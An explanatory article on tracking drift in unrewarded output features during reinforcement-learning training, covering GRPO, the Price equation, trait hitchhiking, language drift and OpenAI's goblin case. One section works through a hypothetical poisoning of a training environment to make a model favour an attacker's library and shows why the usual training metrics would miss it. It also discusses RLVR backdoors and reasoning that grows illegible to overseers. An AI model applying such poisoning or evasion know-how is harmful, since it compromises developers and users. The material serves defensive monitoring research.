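# Monitoring drift in unrewarded output features such as imports and style during training

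## What is an unrewarded output feature, and why would anyone monitor it?

An unrewarded output feature is a measurable property of a language model's output that its developers did not set out to reward during training. Examples include the libraries a program imports, the internet hosts it contacts, the sources an answer recommends and the length of the answer. The idea applies to reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and an algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score covers only a few properties of the output, but the others can change too, sometimes as a by-product of learning and sometimes because someone has tampered with the training material. Monitoring these features means recording them throughout training and investigating any that change.

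Imports are a good example because one short line of code can have large consequences. A library is a package of ready-made code, usually written by someone else. According to *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026), it can bring with it a chain of further packages, bugs, security holes, and continuing upkeep. Coding agents, which plan, write and run code with little supervision, now choose these packages themselves, as *YUL* (2026) describes. They do not always tell the user. In an example from *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a developer asks an agent for a login system, and the agent may import or install a password library without mentioning it in its reply.

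Models also have marked preferences among libraries. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models, all now old, programming tasks that named no library. pandas, a Python package for handling tables, appeared in 58% of the tasks, while Polars, a newer package that does much the same job, appeared in none. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models whose makers have ties to a cloud or software provider with three controls whose makers don't. Six of the ten chose the affiliated provider's services significantly more often than the controls did, by up to 18.8 percentage points, and the gap reached 39.2 points when the models worked as agents. Both studies tested finished models from the outside, so finding out which stage of training produced the preferences would require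 monitoring a model while it trains.

### One step of training

The training discussed here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced in *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open language model. Earlier methods used a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced it with a check that gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise.

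Training tasks come in environments. An environment combines a set of tasks with the tools the model may use and a program, called the verifier, that scores its answers. (Some engineers call each task an environment.) A typical coding environment contains a software project with a bug, lets the model edit files and run commands, and scores the result with unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code does what it should. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the field for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They found that AI labs build some environments themselves and buy others from startups and data vendors, often under contracts worth six or seven figures a quarter. Much of what shapes a model may therefore come from outside the company that trains it.

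A training step begins when the system draws a task, such as a request to read a file of sales records and return the total for each region. The model attempts the task several times, and randomness in its choice of words makes the attempts differ. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and the rollouts for one task form a group. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used 64 rollouts per question. The verifier then scores every rollout. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, tried two scoring rules for code. One gives the share of test cases that the program passes, and the other gives 1 if it passes all of them and 0 otherwise.

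The algorithm next compares each score with the rest of its group. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, gives rollout $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the rollout's reward, $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards spread. Suppose six of eight rollouts pass. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failure −1.73. PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO derives, needed a second model, typically of comparable size, to estimate how much reward to expect; the group average does that job for free. The price is that a group with identical scores teaches the model nothing, since every advantage in it is zero. The *Olmo 3*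 team simply drops such groups.

Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while a clipping rule limits the size of each step. When the verifier scores only the finished answer, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout has the same advantage. The import line and the comments therefore get the same credit as the line that solves the problem, which is why unrewarded features can change.

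An optional penalty keeps the model near its starting point. It is based on KL divergence, which measures how far one model's probabilities have moved from another's. GRPO as first published takes the divergence from a reference copy of the model and subtracts a multiple of it (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*) from the quantity that training maximises. Many teams now leave this penalty out. The *Olmo 3* team removed it and described doing so as common practice. In Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of a widely used open training library, the multiple is zero by default.

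### Two libraries, one score

Suppose two libraries, A and B, handle tables like the sales records equally well. The tests check the totals but not which library produced them, so the choice between A and B is an unrewarded feature. One researcher told Barber and Denain that this is typical of unit tests, since many solutions probably pass and some are better engineered than others. Say the model starts out importing A half the time and B the other half.

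Someone might want the finished model to prefer B, perhaps because they control B and plan to add malicious code to a later version. They could poison the training environment, which means altering it so that training on it instils a behaviour the developer does not want. The crude way is to change the verifier so that a passing answer gets 1.00 if it uses B and 0.99 if it uses A, while failing answers still get 0. The import still counts as an unrewarded feature, because the developer never meant to reward it. In a group of eight where every rollout passes and the imports split evenly, the mean is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005. The B rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the A rollouts −1, the same as four passes and four failures would produce, because each reward's difference from the mean is divided by the standard deviation. Without that division, the same bonus would yield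 advantages of only ±0.005. *Olmo 3* leaves the division out for a different reason, which is that it gives too much weight to questions that are far too easy or far too hard.

A less noticeable attack leaves the verifier unchanged. Many test suites include cases that penalise slow programs, so a timeout looks like an ordinary failure. The attacker could supply the environment with a version of A that runs slowly on certain files, so that half of the A rollouts time out. In a group with four rollouts of each kind, all four B rollouts and two of the A rollouts pass, which gives the B rollouts an average advantage of +0.58 and the A rollouts −0.58. Over many steps the model shifts towards B and times out less often, until every rollout passes. The rewards in the group are then all equal, so the task provides no further training signal, but the preference for B remains unless some other part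 of training undoes it.

The example is invented, but related kinds of tampering do work. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) treats poisoning environments as a separate route of attack from poisoning data. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden behaviour by altering the training data. They left the verifier intact, and ordinary task performance hardly changed.

### What the usual charts would show

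Engineers follow a training run on a dashboard of metrics. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025), a practitioner's guide, recommends four for reinforcement learning: reward, KL divergence, the fraction of updates that hit the clipping limit, and output length. A later part of the guide (von Csefalvay, 2026) puts the spread of rewards within groups first for GRPO, because training stalls when there is no spread. Hugging Face's library logs nearly all of these by default and adds entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. These metrics are good at catching the failures they were designed for, such as padded answers or unstable updates, but none of them records what the outputs contain.

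In the timeout attack, reward rises towards 1, as it would in a healthy run. In the bonus attack, it rises from 0.995 to just under 1.00. An engineer who expected only zeros and ones might notice the odd scores in the raw records, but would probably miss them on an averaged curve. Output length stays about the same if programs written with A and B are about equally long.

KL divergence looks more promising, since it registers any change in the model's probabilities. The trouble is the size of the signal. Let the share of B go from 50% to 95% while everything else about the model stays the same. The divergence of a whole output from the starting model is then

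$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.50} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.50} \approx 0.49$$

and the logged figure is an average over tokens. For a program of 500 tokens that comes to about 0.001. Rollouts of the *Olmo 3* reasoning models average more than 10,000 tokens, which brings it down to 0.00005. The sample code in von Csefalvay's guide prints a warning at 0.5. A team that has switched the penalty off may not get the number at all, because Hugging Face's library logs KL divergence only when the penalty is on.

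The shift is just as hard to see in entropy. If code for the two libraries is equally predictable, entropy falls by the same 0.49 per output as the model settles on B, again spread over all the tokens. It would not change at all if the model went from 95% A to 95% B. The clipping figure is also an average over tokens, so the few that spell out an import barely affect it. But a ten-line script that counts imports would show B's share rising from 50% to 95%.

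### Drift, and where it comes from

That jump is an instance of drift, which is a change during training in how often or how strongly a feature appears. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) formalize this in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. A scoring function assigns a number to each pair of prompt and output, such as 1 if the program imports B and 0 if it does not. The level of the trait is the expected value of that number over the model's outputs. They derive an equation for how the level changes from one training step to the next, and they argue that monitoring of properties the reward does not target should continue throughout training.

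Imports are easiest to count in the training rollouts, which already exist, but the tasks behind those rollouts change during training. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, and the *Olmo 3* system keeps replacing groups whose scores are all alike. If table-handling tasks happen to be easy, they drop out early, and the counts for both A and B fall even though the model's habits have not changed.

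A fixed prompt panel avoids this. The team keeps a set of prompts out of training and gives the same set to every checkpoint (saved copy of the model), so that differences between checkpoints come from the model and not from the prompts. Soubki and colleagues measured outputs on prompts separate from the training batches, and for one experiment they used the same 512 arithmetic questions throughout training.

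The counts also need to be split by environment. Suppose a run uses 50 environments, equally represented in the panel, and B rises from 50% to 95% in the poisoned one alone. The panel average rises by only 0.9 percentage points, which nobody would notice. The unit of monitoring is therefore the cell, which is one feature tracked in one environment. With 200 features and 50 environments there are 10,000 cells, and some will move by chance in a run of any length.

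Apart from chance, a cell can drift because of learning, accident or poisoning. Learning covers cases where B suits the tasks better and cases where the model's better solutions merely tend to use B. An accident is an unintended fault. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain about the number of buggy website clones offered as environments, and a vendor who installs an outdated, slow version of library A has made the same sort of mistake. If someone installs that slow version on purpose, it is poisoning. The two environments would produce identical rollouts, so distinguishing a careless vendor from an attacker would require evidence about the environment itself, such as who chose that version of A and when.

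## Why do features change when no reward targets them?

In the timeout attack, library B became more common because the programs that used it passed more often. The same thing can happen without an attacker. If a feature is more common in passing rollouts than in failing ones, an algorithm that makes passing rollouts more likely will usually make the feature more likely too, whether or not it helped those rollouts pass. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking.

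Soubki and colleagues compare changes in unrewarded features to what happens in animal breeding. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Biologists track such side effects with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. Soubki and colleagues derived the same equation by writing down what one training update does to a language model. This kind of change, called hitchhiking, differs from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the reward. Hitchhiking can happen even when the reward measures exactly what the developer wanted.

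### The Price equation

Take a fixed set of prompts. Let $\Pr_t(x,a)$ be the probability of drawing prompt $x$ from the set and getting output $a$ from the model at step $t$. Let $s(x,a)$ be the feature's score, which for an import is 1 or 0. Its average level is then

$$T_t = \sum_{x,a} \Pr\nolimits_t(x,a)\, s(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_t[s]$$

An update changes the probabilities. Write $\omega_t(x,a) = \Pr_{t+1}(x,a)/\Pr_t(x,a)$ for the factor by which each one changes, so that an output with $\omega_t = 1.05$ has become 5% more likely. The probabilities add up to 1 before and after the update, so the average of $\omega_t$ under the old model is exactly 1. (This assumes that the new model produces nothing that had zero probability before. Language models give almost any string at least a tiny probability, so the assumption is mild.)

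To find the new level, multiply the probability of each output by its factor:

$$T_{t+1} = \sum_{x,a} \Pr\nolimits_t(x,a)\, \omega_t(x,a)\, s(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t s]$$

The old level is $\mathbb{E}_t[s]$, which is the same as $\mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t]\,\mathbb{E}_t[s]$ because the first factor is 1. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\Delta T_t = \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t s] - \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t]\,\mathbb{E}_t[s] = \operatorname{Cov}_t(\omega_t, s)$$

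which is the definition of a covariance. The feature becomes more common if the outputs that have it gained more probability than the average output did.

So far the score of any given output has stayed fixed. If an update can also change the scores, from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, there is an extra term:

$$\Delta T_t = \operatorname{Cov}_t(\omega_t, s_t) + \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t\,(s_{t+1} - s_t)]$$

Soubki and colleagues keep the biologists' names for the two parts, selection and transmission. Transmission is zero for a feature that a script computes from the output alone, since a program that imports pandas does so no matter which checkpoint wrote it. Transmission stops being zero if the team rewrites the script between checkpoints, because the count can then change while the outputs stay the same. Transmission can also matter for features inside the model, such as how active an internal concept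 is, because the same text may produce different internal activity after an update.

The factor $\omega_t$ in this equation covers everything that changed the model's outputs, including the reward, any KL penalty, the clipping rule, and the side effects of storing every behaviour in the same weights. The equation has no separate term for reward, so connecting a feature to reward requires an assumption about how the algorithm turns rewards into probabilities.

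### A library that starts at 5%

Suppose a library appears in 5% of rollouts. Those rollouts pass 70% of the time and the others pass 50% of the time, so the mean reward is 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.51. Suppose also that each update multiplies the probability of a rollout by

$$\omega = 1 + 0.1 \times (\text{reward} - \text{mean reward})$$

This update is simpler than a real one but has a similar general form. It gives a passing rollout a weight of 1.049 and a failing one 0.949. Averaged over passes and failures, the weight is 1.019 for rollouts with the library and 0.999 for those without it. After one step, the library's share rises by 0.095 percentage points, from 5% to 5.095% (0.05 × 1.019).

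The covariance gives the same answer. For a feature that is either present or absent, with share $p$ and a difference $g$ in pass rate between rollouts with and without it, the change in one step is

$$\Delta p = 0.1 \times p\,(1-p) \times g = 0.1 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 0.20 = 0.00095$$

No one would notice a step of that size, but the steps get bigger as the library spreads, until it appears in half of rollouts. If the gap stays at 20 points, each step multiplies the odds of seeing the library by about 1.02. The odds start at 1 to 19, so the library's share of rollouts is about 12% after 50 steps and 28% after 100. It reaches 50% after roughly $\ln 19 / 0.02 \approx 147$ steps and 95% after about 294. Growth is fastest at 50%, at half a percentage point per step, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is one half.

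The gap has to exist among rollouts of the same task. GRPO compares a rollout only with its own group, so a library that turns up mostly in easy tasks can have a high overall pass rate and get no push at all. (Comparing rollouts of the same task is also one way to look for tampering.)

The other assumption, that the gap stays constant, is much harder to defend, because the programs without the library may catch up as the model learns. If the gap halves every 50 steps, the library's share levels off at about 18% and never gets near half. The constant-gap and shrinking-gap cases both satisfy the Price equation at every step. They also start from the same share and pass rates, so nobody could tell them apart from the first batch.

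### Three experiments

Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on a model small enough to calculate exactly. The model is a table of probabilities for 512 prompts, each with 16 possible actions that are equally likely at the start. Every pair of prompt and action has a hidden quality that sets its chance of earning a reward. Each pair also either has or lacks a trait that doesn't affect the reward. The researchers could vary how common the trait was overall and how strongly it correlated with quality. They ran 2,000 GRPO updates, each on 64 prompts with eight sampled actions per prompt.

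The trait rose when it was paired with good quality and fell when it was paired with poor quality, although the reward was identical throughout. This is pure hitchhiking, since the trait cannot cause anything. The curve reconstructed from the Price equation matched the true one, as it had to, because in a table the two sides of the equation are the same sum. Estimating the change from a sample was a more informative check. The estimated change over the whole run was off by at most 0.0052 with at least 64 sampled pairs per update, and the error reached 0.0244 with smaller samples.

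The next experiment used a small but real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. It answered arithmetic questions, such as (36 + 22) × 6, by choosing from four options. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. Some runs had no hints. In the others, every prompt included a hint like "My guess is B," which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. Each version ran three times with different random seeds, for 100 updates of 16 questions with eight responses per question.

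To measure how far the model followed hints, they gave it each test question with two different wrong hints. They counted how often it chose a wrong option when the hint recommended that option, and subtracted how often it chose the same option when the hint recommended another. A score of 0 means that hints have no effect, and 1 means that the model copies every hint. Models trained with hints that were correct at least 50% of the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Models trained with hints of 10% or 25% accuracy, or with no hints, finished with scores near zero. The Price estimate came within 0.033 of the measured change in every version.

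That split makes sense because copying beats guessing only when the hint is right more than a quarter of the time. Copying every hint earns an average reward equal to the hint's accuracy, and guessing among four options earns 0.25. Responses were also limited to 16 tokens, which left little room to work anything out. Copying differs somewhat from the floppy ears, though, because it caused right answers during training, even though nobody set out to reward it. An import could either cause higher reward or merely accompany something that does, and its covariance with reward would be positive in both cases.

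In the last experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked features inside Qwen3.5-2B-Base as it trained on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, few of them active at once. From 32,768 features they picked 15: the five most positively correlated with correct answers before training, the five most negatively correlated, and five controls with almost no correlation. They trained only the layers above the one they measured, so a given text always produced the same feature scores and transmission was zero.

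Over 20 updates, the positively correlated features mostly became more active and the negatively correlated ones mostly became less active, while the controls changed little. Across three runs, the estimated and measured changes from one checkpoint to the next had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02, so the estimates matched the measured changes in size as well as direction.

They then repeated the experiment and let every layer train. Transmission now mattered, but mostly for the positively correlated features, where its average size was 55% of the observed change, compared with 2% for the negatively correlated ones. In one of the positively correlated features, selection and transmission worked in opposite directions. Measured on fresh samples in the first run, selection raised the feature's level by about 0.10 in the first three updates and transmission lowered it by about 0.14.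 Its level therefore fell, although the outputs that activated it were becoming more common. The two effects had the same signs in the other two runs. This cannot happen to a count of imports, which is a good reason to start with features that a script can read from the text.

### An account of the past

The close fits are weaker evidence for a theory than they look, because the Price equation is an identity and always holds if the sampling is correct. They show that a few hundred samples are often enough to estimate its terms. The results about direction, unlike the fits, could have turned out differently. A feature's correlation with reward before training usually indicated whether it would increase or decrease, and the model learned from reliable hints to copy unreliable ones.

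The equation also can't predict anything on its own, because calculating $\omega_t$ requires probabilities from both the current checkpoint and the next one, which must already exist. Soubki and colleagues describe their method as accounting, and say that forecasting would require a further rule for how the model and the covariance evolve. The assumption that the gap stays at 20 points is one such rule, but a poor one. In the GSM8K runs that trained only the upper layers, the features did most of their moving within the first three to five updates, while the share of correct answers in the training batches kept rising, from an average of 16% over the first three batches to 63% over the last three. Extending the features' early trend in a straight line would have badly overestimated their final level.

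The equation also doesn't separate the causes of a change. Suppose a team trains with a reward for passing tests and a small penalty for long programs, and finds that more programs are using library B. A positive covariance confirms that programs with B became more likely, which the team already knew from counting them. It doesn't show whether the tests or the length penalty caused the increase.

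Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), released on 3 December, addresses this question. Apollo Research evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, and the paper's co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, is meant to quantify the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. If developers know which pressure is producing a bad trait, they can change that part of training. Otherwise, they might have to penalise the trait and hope that works.

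Splitting the covariance by cause is at least mathematically reasonable when updates are small, because the logarithm of $\omega_t$ is then approximately proportional to the change in the model's weights. If that change is the sum of a part due to the tests and a part due to the length penalty, the covariance is also approximately a sum of two parts, and each can be estimated separately. The approximation gets worse as steps get larger. Common optimisers such as Adam would also need some care, because their momentum makes part of each update depend on earlier batches.

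Breaking down feature changes by training pressure would not show whether anyone intended them. In the timeout attack, the pressure comes from the tests whether someone installed the slow library on purpose or by mistake.

### Drift by luck

Some features change even though they have no connection to reward. In the earlier example, libraries A and B are equally good. If programs pass half the time with either one, a group with four rollouts of each will have the same number of A and B passes only 27% of the time. In the other 73% of cases, one library does better by luck, its rollouts get the higher average advantage, and the model shifts a little towards it. The next group may well push the other way, but the pushes don't cancel exactly. Biologists call the equivalent in small populations genetic drift.

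How much this adds up to depends on the size of the batch. Suppose B has a share of 50%, and the weights are the ones from the 5% example, applied to whatever covariance happens to occur in a batch of $n$ rollouts. The typical random change in one step is

$$0.1 \times \frac{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5}\,\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5}}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.025}{\sqrt{n}}$$

or about 0.11 percentage points for 512 rollouts. Random steps grow with the square root of their number, so the share will typically have wandered by about 1.1 points after 100 steps and 3.5 after 1,000. Selection grows in direct proportion. Over the same 1,000 steps, a difference in pass rate of just 0.14 percentage points would move B about as far as luck does. In large batches, then, luck should matter mainly for features with next to no link to reward. With 128 rollouts per batch, as in the hint experiment, the random part doubles.

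*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a paper about models that collapse onto a few strategies, contains a more general version of this. Rearranged slightly, the equation for the change in probability of one particular attempt $\tau$ in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) is

$$\Delta \pi(\tau) = \eta\,\pi(\tau)\,f(\tau) + \eta\,\pi(\tau)\,\xi^{\text{data}} + \xi^{\text{batch}}$$

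Here $\pi(\tau)$ is the attempt's current probability, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $f(\tau)$ is the average push from reward. The two $\xi$ terms are noise, one from the choice of prompts and the other from the sampled batch. $f(\tau)$ includes the rewards of other attempts, each weighted by how strongly training on that attempt affects $\tau$.

The push from reward is multiplied by $\pi(\tau)$, so attempts that are already common gain the most from it. This is one form of the "rich-get-richer" dynamics in Geodesic's post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, which uses a toy model to show how a model's state before heavy reinforcement learning affects where it ends up.

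The same factor holds back a rare feature. If a library appears in one rollout in a thousand, a batch of 512 has a 60% chance of not containing it, and the algorithm then has nothing to reinforce directly. Soubki and colleagues found that in their probability table, a trait that no action displays can't change, however strongly it would correlate with reward.

Training can make a neural network more likely to do something even in situations where it never tried it. The models in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) learn when to use a key, which usually works, and when to switch to a hammer after the key has failed. Where switching was already rare, training mostly made it rarer, cutting the hammer's small probability by between a quarter and a half. But in one run the model never tried the hammer under a particular rule, and its probability of switching to the hammer under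 that rule still rose by 93 percentage points. The most likely explanation is that the model learned to switch under other rules, and this carried over through the weights they share. A library could therefore become more common in an environment where no rewarded rollout used it.

Luck comes from more than the sampled prompts and outputs, and real runs can differ by more than the simple formula suggests. For example, one of the GSM8K controls had almost no correlation with reward at the start. When Soubki and colleagues trained all the layers, selection over the first three updates lowered it by 0.14 in one run, 0.04 in another and 0.01 in the last. The runs had the same data and settings but differed in the order of the questions, the sampled outputs and the random starting values of the trained parts. The size of the change varied more than tenfold, but the control fell in all three runs,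 and three runs are too few to rule out a weak systematic push.

Luck also makes the word "hitchhiking" slippery. Soubki and colleagues define a hitchhiker as any trait that the reward doesn't explicitly target and whose average covariance with $\omega_t$ over a run is not zero. For a feature of the output, those covariances add up to its total change. By that definition every unrewarded feature that ends a run somewhere other than where it started has hitchhiked, including one that wandered there by chance. It is more useful to keep the word for features that moved because they tend to occur in outputs that earn high reward. (Habits can spread by other routes as well, for example when a developer trains a new model on an old one's outputs.)

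### How far can a feature go?

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) ask instead what limits drift. They focus on the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In some models this reasoning has become hard for people to read, which makes it harder to check what the model is planning.

They define language drift as a distance from human writing. Let $P$ be the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write in response to a prompt $x$, and let $\pi$ be the model's. The drift is the average KL divergence between them:

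$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

They then compare RLVR with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples. In their proofs, an RLVR run is any sequence of models whose expected reward never decreases, where the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A supervised run is any sequence of models whose fit to the examples never gets worse. They also assume that vocabulary and text length are finite, that every possible text has nonzero probability, and that the training data favours some answers over others.

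Under these assumptions, language drift provably has no upper limit in RLVR but a finite one in supervised fine-tuning. Supervised training scores the reasoning along with the answer, so a model that strays too far from the examples fits them worse. In RLVR, the verifier scores only the answer, so the reasoning can turn into anything that still leads to it.

This result is weaker than it sounds, partly because the definition of a run is so loose. It includes no learning rate, clipping or gradient, so a sequence that jumps from plain English to gibberish in one step counts as RLVR as long as the reward doesn't drop. GRPO doesn't take steps like that. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that RLVR provides a setting in which drift can arise but doesn't itself cause it, and they cite other research suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

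An unbounded divergence can also come from a mild change in the text. Suppose people write "so" half the time and "therefore" the other half, and a model gradually stops using "therefore", though every sentence it writes is still good English. When the word's probability reaches 1%, the divergence is about 1.6. At one in a million it is about 6.2, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

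The same point affects Sullivan and Koller's other main theorem, which is that limiting language drift always limits the reward a model can reach. A model gets the highest possible reward by putting all the probability on the most likely correct answer. This makes the divergence infinite even if the reasoning doesn't change, because people sometimes give other answers. Sullivan and Koller concede this but argue that it should still count as language drift, because on a problem that people usually get wrong, a model that wrote their faulty reasoning and then gave the right answer would be using the words to mean something else. That is a fair point about meaning, but it doesn't establish that legible reasoning reduces performance in practice, and they have not yet tested this theorem experimentally.

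The theorems generalize the lesson of the timeout attack. Even if the reward never falls, the features it ignores can change in almost any way, so monitoring has to measure those features to find out whether they did.

Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on GSM8K. Base models have had no training beyond predicting text. Each model went through five runs of RLVR and five of supervised fine-tuning, for 30 runs in all. Sullivan and Koller couldn't compare the outputs with human language directly, so they tested how easy the reasoning was to follow. They cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through, and three other models guessed the final answer from the fragment without seeing the question. They counted the reasoning as more legible the more often these guesses matched the original model's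 answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

The table gives the area under the curve for RLVR minus that for supervised fine-tuning, so negative numbers mean the RLVR reasoning was harder to follow. The readers were either those three outside models or the other four runs of the same model with the same kind of training (sibling runs).

| Model | Outside readers | Sibling runs |
|---|---|---|
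| Llama | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Qwen's reasoning stayed as readable as its supervised counterpart's. Sullivan and Koller think this is because Qwen could already do the task. Before training, it gave a correct answer in about 61% of cases but often carried on and invented further questions, so learning to stop was much of what it had to learn. Llama and Gemma began at 8% and 3%, and had to find new ways of solving the problems. Sullivan and Koller hypothesise that new behaviour brings new language. The pattern held when they compared checkpoints with similar accuracy, so differences in accuracy don't explain it. But Qwen is the only model in the comparison that could already do the task, and it differs from the other two in many other ways.

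The paper concludes from the sibling results that each RLVR run of Llama and Gemma drifted in its own direction. If all five had drifted the same way, siblings should have found the reasoning easy to read. This fits rich-get-richer dynamics, in which small chance differences early in training can persist, but the evidence is indirect. The supervised runs all imitated the same written solutions, so they share a style that makes them easier for one another to read. Muddled reasoning is also hard for any reader to follow, including a sibling, even if it is muddled in the same way each time. A more direct test would count particular words and phrases in each run and check whether their frequencies differ across the five seeds.

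## What has such drift looked like in real models?

The best-documented case in a commercial model concerns the word "goblin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the models behind ChatGPT began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. These references became more common over several releases, although nobody had asked for them.

### The goblins

In November 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not look especially alarming at the time, since a rare word can become 2.75 times as common and still be rare.

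A few months later GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise, and OpenAI looked at where the words were coming from. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT. One of the options, Nerdy, added a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) calling for playful language and enjoyment of the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses held the remaining 33.3%, so the word was about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere:

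$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

OpenAI took the clustering as evidence against a broad internet trend, which it expected to spread more evenly. That doesn't quite follow, because a prompt that asks for playfulness would also bring out a fashionable word. But the clustering did give the investigators a place to start looking for the cause.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The difference in average reward between the two sets is the within-task reward gap. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored outputs containing either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. If the words were unrelated to the score, this figure should have been about 50%. It doesn't measure the size of the gap in any dataset.

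This explained the goblin mentions under the Nerdy prompt but not those elsewhere, because OpenAI applied that reward only when the prompt was present. The researchers therefore tracked mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. They concluded that the habit had transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it, much as tool-switching transferred in the key-and-hammer experiment.

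The same proportional increase can produce very different absolute increases. Suppose "goblin" appears once in 10,000 responses without the prompt and 78 times in 10,000 with it. If both rates triple, the first rises by 2 mentions per 10,000 responses and the second by 156. An alarm set to trigger at a fixed rise in percentage points could easily detect the second increase and miss the first.

The habit could also pass from one model to the next. Developers often reuse a model's rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If reward has made a tic common in those rollouts, a model trained to imitate them picks it up even where no reward favours it. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further searching identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The search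 did not measure how much of the later rise these examples caused.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Its creature count rose above GPT-5.4's even though OpenAI never offered Nerdy with it. OpenAI had already measured the drift in November, before it trained GPT-5.5.

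"Goblin" is an awkward example of an unrewarded feature because a reward accidentally favoured it. It is still a hitchhiker in Soubki and colleagues' sense, since the reward did not explicitly target it. The scorer may have given higher scores to mentions of creatures, which would make this an unintended version of the bonus for library B, or to playful writing that happened to contain them. OpenAI's account favours the first explanation, but a within-task gap would appear in either case. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same output and scoring it again would help distinguish the two.

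Outsiders could also see the habit, given enough text. Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, plotted the use of creature words across GPT versions in its own traffic, where no system prompt suppressed them, and confirmed the trend. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Arena's finding and adds small tests. In one, five versions were each asked ten times what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 mentioned goblins once each, and the three later versions never did. In another, where the answers were single words beginning with G, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times out of ten and GPT-5.5 never did. These two tests alone would have suggested that GPT-5.5 had lost the habit.

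### Inside a training run

The 175% rise comes from comparing ChatGPT before and after a launch. A new release may differ from the old one in its base model, data, rewards and system prompt, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of training. OpenAI came much closer to isolating it by tracking mentions during training. Few developers publish measurements of this kind, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, contains several.

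DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model with GRPO. It rewarded correct answers and the use of tags to mark off the reasoning, but did not constrain the content of the reasoning. The model sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single piece of reasoning. DeepSeek observed this particularly when the training prompts involved several languages, and attributes it to the base model having been trained mainly on text in English and Chinese.

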